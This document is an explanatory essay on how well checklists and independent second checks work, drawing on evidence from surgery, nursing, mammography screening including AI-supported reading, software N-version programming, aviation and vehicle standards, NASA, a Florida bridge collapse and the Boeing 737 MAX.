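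The same observers found that only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting the line, rather than fill it in afterwards as a record, and only two consistently used it during insertion. In the unit that changed most, a senior nurse watched the insertions at first, and the doctors encouraged her to interrupt them, including the consultants, the most senior doctors. In another unit, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves for protection because the consultant in charge did so and would allow nothing else. A nurse could use the checklist to stop a mistake in the first unit, but it would have made little difference in the second.

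### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud during three pauses.

| Pause | When | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | The patient has confirmed their identity, the operation and their consent; everyone knows about allergies; the oxygen monitor works |
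| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone gives their name and role; the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss; the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | Needles, sponges and instruments are all accounted for; specimens have the right labels; the team discusses concerns about recovery |

Many items on the surgical checklist, like those on a cockpit checklist, require someone to confirm a fact that anyone in the room could check. The introductions and the surgeon's briefing instead require a short conversation. They might help because a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to object later, or because the anaesthetist learns in time to prepare that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding.

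Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They first recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients having operations other than heart surgery. They then told each hospital's lead investigator about shortcomings in the hospital's practice, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and followed another 3,955 patients. They counted deaths and major complications in hospital for up to 30 days after the operation.

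The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative reduction of 47 per cent. The absolute reduction was 0.7 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 143 operations. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, a relative reduction of 36 per cent. The absolute reduction was 4 percentage points, or one patient spared complications for every 25 operations.

The 47 per cent figure is based on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough calculation from those counts, ignoring differences between hospitals, puts the reduction in the death rate between about 17 and 65 per cent. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

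One hospital in a poorer country improved far more than the rest. Its staff went from giving antibiotics at the right time in 30 per cent of operations to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Without this hospital, complications across the study would still have fallen significantly, from about 10 to 7 per cent.

The results at another hospital, in a high-income country, are harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff at this hospital carried out all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The briefings might explain this, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them during the study. People may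 also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but this rules out only part of the effect, because teams without an observer also knew about the study.

Hospitals adopted surgical checklists before stronger evidence was available. According to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), four countries had already set up national programmes when the study's results came out. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the research, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklists. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that British authorities required every hospital in England and Wales to adopt one by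 February 2010.

### Ontario's 101 hospitals

In July 2010, Ontario began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed during a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and another after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

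Even with this many operations, such low death rates make it hard to distinguish a small benefit from none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, which excludes a reduction close to the 47 per cent seen in the eight hospitals but not a smaller one. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the second period. The death rate among emergency patients fell by a similar proportion, from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent, and that fall was also not statistically significant.

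Like Haynes and colleagues, Urbach and colleagues used a before-and-after design, so a general trend could distort their results too. But surgery tends to become safer over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was. Such a trend is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

The Ontario count of complications is less reliable because it came from administrative records, which miss many complications that a trained data collector would find. The records listed wound infections after 0.61 per cent of operations, compared with 6.2 per cent in the eight hospitals before the checklist. Much of this gap reflects easier operations, since 61 per cent of Ontario's patients went home the same day and a fifth had eye surgery. But the records could also have missed an improvement in wound infections. Deaths are much harder to miss, so they give the strongest evidence against a large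 effect.

### The Norwegian trial

By then, a conventional randomised trial had become difficult because many hospitals already had to use the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every group eventually gets the treatment, but each starts at a different time. After three months of ordinary surgery, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one by one, three to four weeks apart, in random order. Comparing the specialties that had started with those still waiting helps separate the checklist's effect from a general trend.

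| Study | Outcome | Before or without checklist | With checklist | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7 points | 47% |
| Eight hospitals | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 4.0 points | 36% |
| Ontario | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.06 points | 8% (not significant) |
| Ontario | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.04 points | 1% (not significant) |
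| Norway | Deaths | 1.6% | 1.0% | about 0.5 points | about a third (not significant) |
| Norway | Complications | 19.9% | 12.4% | 7.5 points | 38% |

The Norwegian figure of 12.4 per cent covers all 3,083 operations after the checklist's introduction, whether or not the team used it. The often-quoted lower figure, 11.5 per cent, and the death rate with the checklist cover only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts. Nearly all of the fall in deaths came from the smaller hospital, where the death rate dropped from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent. In the larger hospital it dropped from 1.4 to 1.3 per cent.

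This is better evidence than the earlier studies, but it has weaknesses. Orthopaedic surgery, which has far fewer complications than heart surgery, made up 33 per cent of the operations without the checklist and 55 per cent of those with a completed one. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, health and other factors, which barely changed the result. But they treated the operations as independent, although those within a specialty share surgeons, wards and routines. With only five specialties, the true margin of error is probably much wider than they reported.

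I calculate from the published percentages that about 15 per cent of the 820 operations with an incomplete checklist, or none, led to complications, compared with 19.9 per cent of operations before the checklist was introduced. Completing part of the list may have helped. But something else may also have improved, such as the mix of patients, and then the checklist would deserve less credit for the results in the completed cases too.

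### Boxes ticked and conversations held

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010 on. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who doubted such figures. If he was right, Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of a government requiring a checklist rather than the effect of surgical teams using one properly. Their data only partly support this reading. No rule required hospitals to train their teams, but 97 of the 101 ran an educational programme or something similar when they introduced the checklist, and hospitals that adopted it early did no better than those that adopted it late.

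Other researchers have found much lower completion. In the Norwegian trial, nurses recorded during each operation whether the team had gone through the list. Teams completed all three parts 73 per cent of the time, even though staff had attended lectures on how to use it. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory.

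In the Dutch study, the odds of death compared with the period before the checklist were 77 per cent lower for patients whose team completed the list, 16 per cent higher (a difference that could be due to chance) when the team completed part of it, and 57 per cent higher when the team did not use it at all. It makes little sense that skipping the checklist would be much more dangerous than never having had one. The patient's condition probably affected whether the team completed the list. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding to death may well skip it, and a patient who dies on the operating table never reaches the final pause. Urbach and colleagues likewise think that this kind of selection explains much of the pattern. The 77 per cent figure therefore does not show what full completion would achieve.

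Even a completed checklist is weak evidence of how well the team went through it. Airline pilots sometimes answer "Set" without looking at the switch, and a surgeon can agree that there are no concerns without stopping to think. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale for rating how well a team behaves while going through the checklist, which measures this more directly than a count of ticked items. None of the large studies used such a rating to explain its results.

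### How large is the effect?

Most of the early evidence came from before-and-after studies. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three of them, in which deaths fell by 43 per cent and complications by 37 per cent after the checklist was introduced. Pooling reduces the role of chance, but it can't remove a bias that all three studies share. Publication adds another bias, because thousands of hospitals have introduced checklists, and those that improved by luck are the most likely to write up their results. A 2011 review, *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, had already found only limited evidence that hospital checklists work.

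Haynes and colleagues argued that a general trend could not produce such large improvements in under a year. However, catheter infections in England fell by more than half in about two years with no clear contribution from the programme, which weakens this argument a little. Still, nothing suggests that surgical deaths were falling nearly that fast in eight cities at once.

The Ontario and Norwegian results are both consistent with a reduction in deaths of about a tenth, but also with no reduction. A tenth is slightly below the bottom of the range for the eight hospitals. The Norwegian trial supports a substantial reduction in complications, perhaps a third, but it covered only two hospitals. The benefit probably depends on what a hospital was doing before. A hospital that gives antibiotics late in most operations can gain a lot from a list that mentions them, while one that already takes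 every step can gain little from the list except the conversation it prompts.

The checklist takes so little time that even a small effect would justify using it. In the eight hospitals it took at most a month to introduce, and in Norway operations took no longer with it. But a hospital that expects deaths to halve may conclude that it has solved surgical safety, and put off changes that would improve safety more.

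### Is it the list or the teamwork?

At the hospital where wound infections fell sharply, staff gave antibiotics on time far more often, which other research had already shown prevents infections. That single checklist item could explain the result without any improvement in teamwork. However, three of the eight hospitals moved the antibiotics into the operating room, a change to the system that a list alone would not have made.

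The evidence for teamwork is less direct. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with similarly large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list that covered the patient's whole stay. But those studies were mostly observational too, and a hospital willing to train all its surgical teams may also be improving in other ways. In Norway, complications fell although a survey found no improvement in safety culture. But Haugen and colleagues noticed that teams began to pause, introduce themselves and brief one another, so their behaviour may have changed before their attitudes did.

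A trial could settle the matter by giving some teams only the factual items and others the whole list, including the briefings, but none of these studies did this. Without such a trial, the safest reading is that a checklist works when it names a step that people often skip and that is known to prevent harm, and when someone in the room can stop the work if the step hasn't been done. The nurse with the catheter checklist in Michigan met both conditions, but a surgical team that ticks the boxes after the operation meets neither.

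## When does a second check catch what the first one missed?

A second checker can only help with errors that the first one missed, and it catches fewer of them when both checkers tend to miss the same things.

Suppose that each checker misses a share p of all errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error with probability p × p. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

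both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which is how much more often both checkers miss the same error than they would by chance.

If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors (p = 0.3) and their misses are independent, 9 per cent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the figure is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5 per cent. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 30, and the second catches 21 of those if the misses are independent but only ten or 11 if they are correlated. In general, the second checker catches the first one's misses at (1 − ρ) times their usual rate, so a correlation of 0.5 halves that rate.

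Checkers who never meet can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Each checker misses 30 per cent overall, so if their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss 9 per cent of the errors. In fact both miss 1 per cent of the easy errors and 25 per cent of the hard ones, which is 13 per cent overall.

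### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, which relies on independent errors. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million.

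*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a trusted version.

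Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 126 inputs, a tenth of the actual number. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, that pair would be expected to share less than one.

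The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four programs compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the precision these programs used. When testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove one person's random slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share.

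Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They blamed its results on casual classroom programming and inadequate testing. Their own study of six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that programs should be judged by whether they fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Some of their own programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA study had not tested whether its programs failed on the same input, and its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs were bound to be alike. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, used a method close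 to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but their critics had no measurements of coincident failure of their own. The experiment covered only one problem, and students wrote the programs, none longer than about 1,000 lines. Extra versions still reduced failures. In the reply, a single program fails on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs and a voting group of three on 0.004 per cent, a rate 15 to 20 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been several hundred times lower.

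Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment, however large, can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. American regulators, for instance, want critical airliner systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of running. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), programmers are trying multiple versions again now that AI has made them easy to produce. Versions from similar AI models may share mistakes, though, just as the students' programs did.

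### The second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. Two of those three measured its effect on errors. One linked double checks to fewer errors, and the other found no significant difference. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

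Some positive results came from flawed comparisons. In one insulin trial, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. People report only some of their errors, so the double-checking group would have looked better even if the second nurse had prevented no errors.

The studies also rarely recorded how the second nurse checked. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for example by asking, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, isn't it?" The second nurse then tends to look for confirmation.

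In 2016, researchers shadowed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required independent checks for 3,563 of the doses, and a flow chart explained how to do them. The nurses checked 92.5 per cent of these in the primed way and only 36, or 1 per cent, independently. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

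Only 231 of these doses had no complete double check, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Where the policy left the decision to the nurses, double-checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful, but more careful nurses may also have asked more often.

The Sydney study could not show what independent checks achieve, because the nurses hardly ever did them. A randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), measured this in simulations. The researchers planted a known number of errors in sets of medicines, and 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked the sets alone and in independent pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and pairs caught 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated,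 pairs would have caught 88.6 per cent. Pairs took about five minutes longer per set.

| Catch rate | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses, if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced pairs came close to full independence. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs than alone. They may have done worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Shared blind spots can't make a pair worse than one nurse, so the newer nurses probably checked less carefully when they knew that someone else would check too. Their catch rate was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Skitka suspected the same social loafing in her two-person crews. The trial had only 41 pairs, so the difference by experience needs to be replicated before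 a hospital relies on it.

In an earlier simulation, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*) planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. According to Koyama and colleagues' review, pairs caught both errors more often when they checked independently than when one nurse primed the other. Even so, only a third of the nurses in the double-check group caught the wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent in the single-check group. The two groups also handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

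### Two readers for every mammogram

The best evidence that a second check can work comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two specialists read each mammogram, and many use a third reader or a panel to settle disagreements (arbitration). In the United States, usually only one specialist reads each mammogram.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of results for 805,206 women in England. Radiology Monthly (2019) gives the main figures. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers, about 9 per cent. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 per cent of women for further tests. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration lowered it to 4.08 per cent. A second reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer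 women than the first reader alone would have.

The 9 per cent may overstate the benefit of a second reader, for two reasons. The first reader knew someone else would look, and might have read more carefully alone. The extra cancers were also more often ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never do harm.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in a Dutch region where two radiologists worked without seeing each other's decisions. The region recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, without arbitration. The second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, but also 530 false alarms, more than six for each extra cancer.

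We can also compare the Dutch figures with the formula. There were 866 cancers in total, including those that doctors diagnosed in the two years after screening. The first radiologist missed 250 of them, and the second also missed 168 of those 250.

| | Missed by one checker | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 0.5 |
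| Nurses in the 2026 trial | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% | 0.49 |
| Dutch radiologists | 28.9% | 8.3% | 19.4% | 0.54 |

The last column assumes that both checkers in a pair are equally good. It also overstates how far they share blind spots, because some of the Dutch cancers were not yet visible at screening and part of the nurses' shortfall came from loafing. Still, in both settings the second check caught only about a third of what the first had missed, roughly half of what independent checks would be expected to catch.

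### Hiding the first answer

In English breast screening, the reporting software can hide the first reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" instead. The first reader chooses whether to turn this on, and the second can change the setting. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found that the second reader was blind to the first reader's opinion for only 34.2 per cent of 1.1 million women.

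When the first reader had flagged a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if they could not see that decision and 33.0 per cent if they could. When the first reader had seen no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Readers flag only about one woman in 20, so the second reader already expects "no problem", whereas a flag is a reason to look for something. Agreement on a flag can also do harm, because many centres send only disagreements to arbitration, so a false alarm that both readers accept is not checked there.

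The effect on patients was small. Centres recalled 3.96 per cent of women after blind second readings and 4.16 per cent after non-blind ones, and found cancers at almost the same rate. First readers, who had no earlier decision to influence them, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so part of the gap reflects differences between centres. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study without arbitration, in which blind double reading caught 83 per cent of cancers and non-blind reading 76 per cent, but blind reading led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. Arbitration may make blinding less important, because it re-examines some of the first reader's false alarms.

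### Replacing most second readings with AI

Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could do much of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

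*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of mammograms went to a single reader. According to the review *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent with no significant rise in false alarms.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Their number is a better test of whether AI-supported screening is safe than the number of cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading.

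That is 12 per cent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse, and the result just met that standard. Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have been noticed. The European panel takes the more favourable view that most were small invasive tumours whose early discovery helps the patient.

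MASAI therefore shows that a hospital can drop most second human readings without an evident loss if AI chooses which ones to keep and helps radiologists with the readings that remain. It can't show which role mattered more, because the same women received both. The AI also wasn't an independent reader, because radiologists could see its findings, and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway them. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists blind to the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that any mammogram above a set risk score went to the radiologists' consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and that this worked better than double reading alone.

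### What a useful second check needs

A second checker needs their own access to the evidence. A nurse who looks only at a full syringe can't tell whether the first nurse misread the prescription. The checker also needs to know what to compare. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which second nurses with a checklist caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors, and 80 per cent when the checklist also told them to verify the patient's identity.

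The second checker should reach a judgement before seeing the first one's answer. Software can enforce this for mammograms, where each reader works alone at a screen. Enforcing it is harder at a bedside, where the first nurse is in the room with the medicine and a written policy has little effect on what that nurse says.

Finding a checker who is likely to make different errors is harder still. A different background may not be enough. One student in Knight and Leveson's experiment had more than ten years of professional programming experience, but that student's program still failed on the same inputs as one by a student with none. An AI and a radiologist may differ more than two radiologists do, which may partly explain MASAI's results.

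People who don't have time for a proper check will do something quicker that is recorded the same way. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the main reasons nurses skip double checks. ECRI recommends using independent checks selectively. The MASAI trial did this with mammograms, using a second radiologist only for the roughly 10% with the highest risk scores.

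Finally, a disagreement has to be able to stop the work. Koyama and colleagues note that junior nurses may not correct a senior colleague's mistake, and that Douglass and colleagues saw this happen. A rule can make it unnecessary for junior staff to challenge senior colleagues. In English breast screening, a disagreement between readers goes to arbitration whoever is senior. Engineers have built the same rule into machines. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used a backup procedure, without the crew or the computer first having to work out which program was right.

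## How does safety-critical engineering organise independent review?

The two flap programs on the Airbus A310 checked each other in flight. Most review in engineering happens earlier, while a design is easy to change. Companies and regulators set rules for who does this review, how separate reviewers must be from the author, and what happens when reviewers object.

### Fagan's inspections

The best-known review method for software came from IBM. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), described a team of four: the program's designer, the programmer who writes the code, a tester and a moderator. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. An inspection has up to five steps:

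1. In an overview, the team learns what the design is for. Code inspections skip this step.
2. Each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. At the meeting, a reader paraphrases the material piece by piece while the others look for errors. In a design inspection, the reader is usually the programmer who has to turn the design into code, so misunderstandings come out before anyone builds on them. The team records errors but does not discuss how to fix them.
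4. The author corrects the errors.
5. The moderator confirms that the author has resolved every one. If more than 5 per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

For inspections of operating-system code, Fagan suggested covering 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. He also suggested sessions of no more than two hours, because people start to find fewer errors after that. At those rates, four people spend about 59 working hours on 1,000 lines before correcting any errors. Inspections of business programs went four to six times faster.

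At the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82 per cent of the known errors in a program of 4,439 lines. Testing found the rest, and no more turned up in the first six months of use. In an IBM operating-system project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. These catch rates are upper limits, because they leave out errors that nobody found. Fagan also compared inspected code with code that had gone through a walk-through, a looser meeting led by the code's author. The inspected code had 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing, though differences between the programs or programmers may explain part of the gap. Fagan had developed the inspection method for his employer, and he cautioned that his results could not represent every situation.

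A Fagan inspection is only partly independent because the designer and the programmer are both on the team. The moderator is an outsider who decides whether the corrections are good enough.

### More independence for more dangerous software

Aviation rules require more independent checking where a failure could do more harm. Aircraft makers normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They first assess what would happen if a piece of software failed, and this sets its level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, gives these totals:

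| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that need an independent check, so the two levels differ mainly in who does the checking.

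Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence requires only that someone who did not produce the item verify it, so a colleague from the same team can qualify. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA expects applicants to meet every objective for their software's level. Regulators may not look closely at the work themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115C* (2013) left the agency's involvement to its own discretion.

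The scheme also depends on the first assessment. If a manufacturer underestimates the harm a failure could cause, it will assign too low a level and the software will get fewer independent checks.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, grades the reviewer's independence from the author on a scale from I0 to I3. I0 recommends a review by someone other than the author, and I1 requires it. I2 requires a reviewer from another team who reports to a different direct superior. I3 requires a reviewer who is independent of the author's department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. Carmakers rate hazards from A up to D, and the overall safety assessment requires I3 for hazards rated D. DO-178C instead mostly requires a second person for more of the checks as the danger increases.

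### NASA after Challenger

A colleague who reviews someone else's work may still want the project to finish on time. This problem became prominent at NASA after a seal in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated found that, at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw their development. It recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA.

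After the National Research Council also called for independent checks of the shuttle's software, NASA opened a facility in West Virginia in 1993 for independent verification and validation of its most critical programs. Verification means checking that software meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification describes what the mission needs. An engineering standard, IEEE 1012, defines three forms of independence for this work:

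- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help to develop the system. They work out the problem for themselves and, where possible, use their own tools.
- Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so a project that is short of money can't cut it.

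### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, a concrete footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto a busy road, killing six people. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on a joint at the north end and overestimated the joint's strength. The bridge had a single row of supports, so if one failed, the whole span would fall.

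Florida required an outside firm to verify unusual designs like this one, using different software and its own methods. FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside reviewer. When the state insisted, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering firm Louis Berger offered a "very thorough" review for $110,000, while two competitors asked for $85,000 and $63,000. A day later, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks instead of ten.

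Louis Berger then built its own computer model of the finished bridge. The firm did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, when the forces were different. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the designer had not agreed to the time and money. Louis Berger still signed letters certifying that it had verified the plans. It was not qualified for the job, because the state had rejected its 2013 application to do this type of work. The state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further.

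This review looked independent because a separate company did it with separate software. But the formula for correlated checks assumes that both checkers examine all of the work, and a reviewer who leaves out the joints cannot catch errors there. FIGG also chose the reviewer and negotiated the fee, so the review had little financial independence.

The NTSB concluded that the collapse "might have been prevented" if Florida's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check every joint. This seems plausible because some of FIGG's own models had produced reasonable estimates of the forces, but the designers did not always use them. A reviewer who calculated the forces separately would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict with the design.

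Another opportunity for review came later, when cracks appeared on 24 February and grew to more than 40 times the width engineers usually accept. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented a plan to retighten the steel rods in the damaged part of the bridge. FIGG considered this a return to an earlier condition, not a design change, so no outside engineer reviewed the plan. The bridge fell just after workers retightened the rods. The designer, the builder, the university, the inspection firm and the state all knew about the cracks, but none closed the road.

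### The Boeing 737 MAX

Louis Berger's review did not cover the fatal flaw, whereas with the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the people responsible for checking the aircraft raised the right concerns but the regulator did not hear about them. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

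Like regulators in other countries, the FAA has long allowed qualified employees of manufacturers to carry out some of its checks. These employees know the product better than an outsider could, but the manufacturer pays them. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans that covered MCAS.

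The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that four of these representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which MCAS activated wrongly. The Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives told the FAA about the test.

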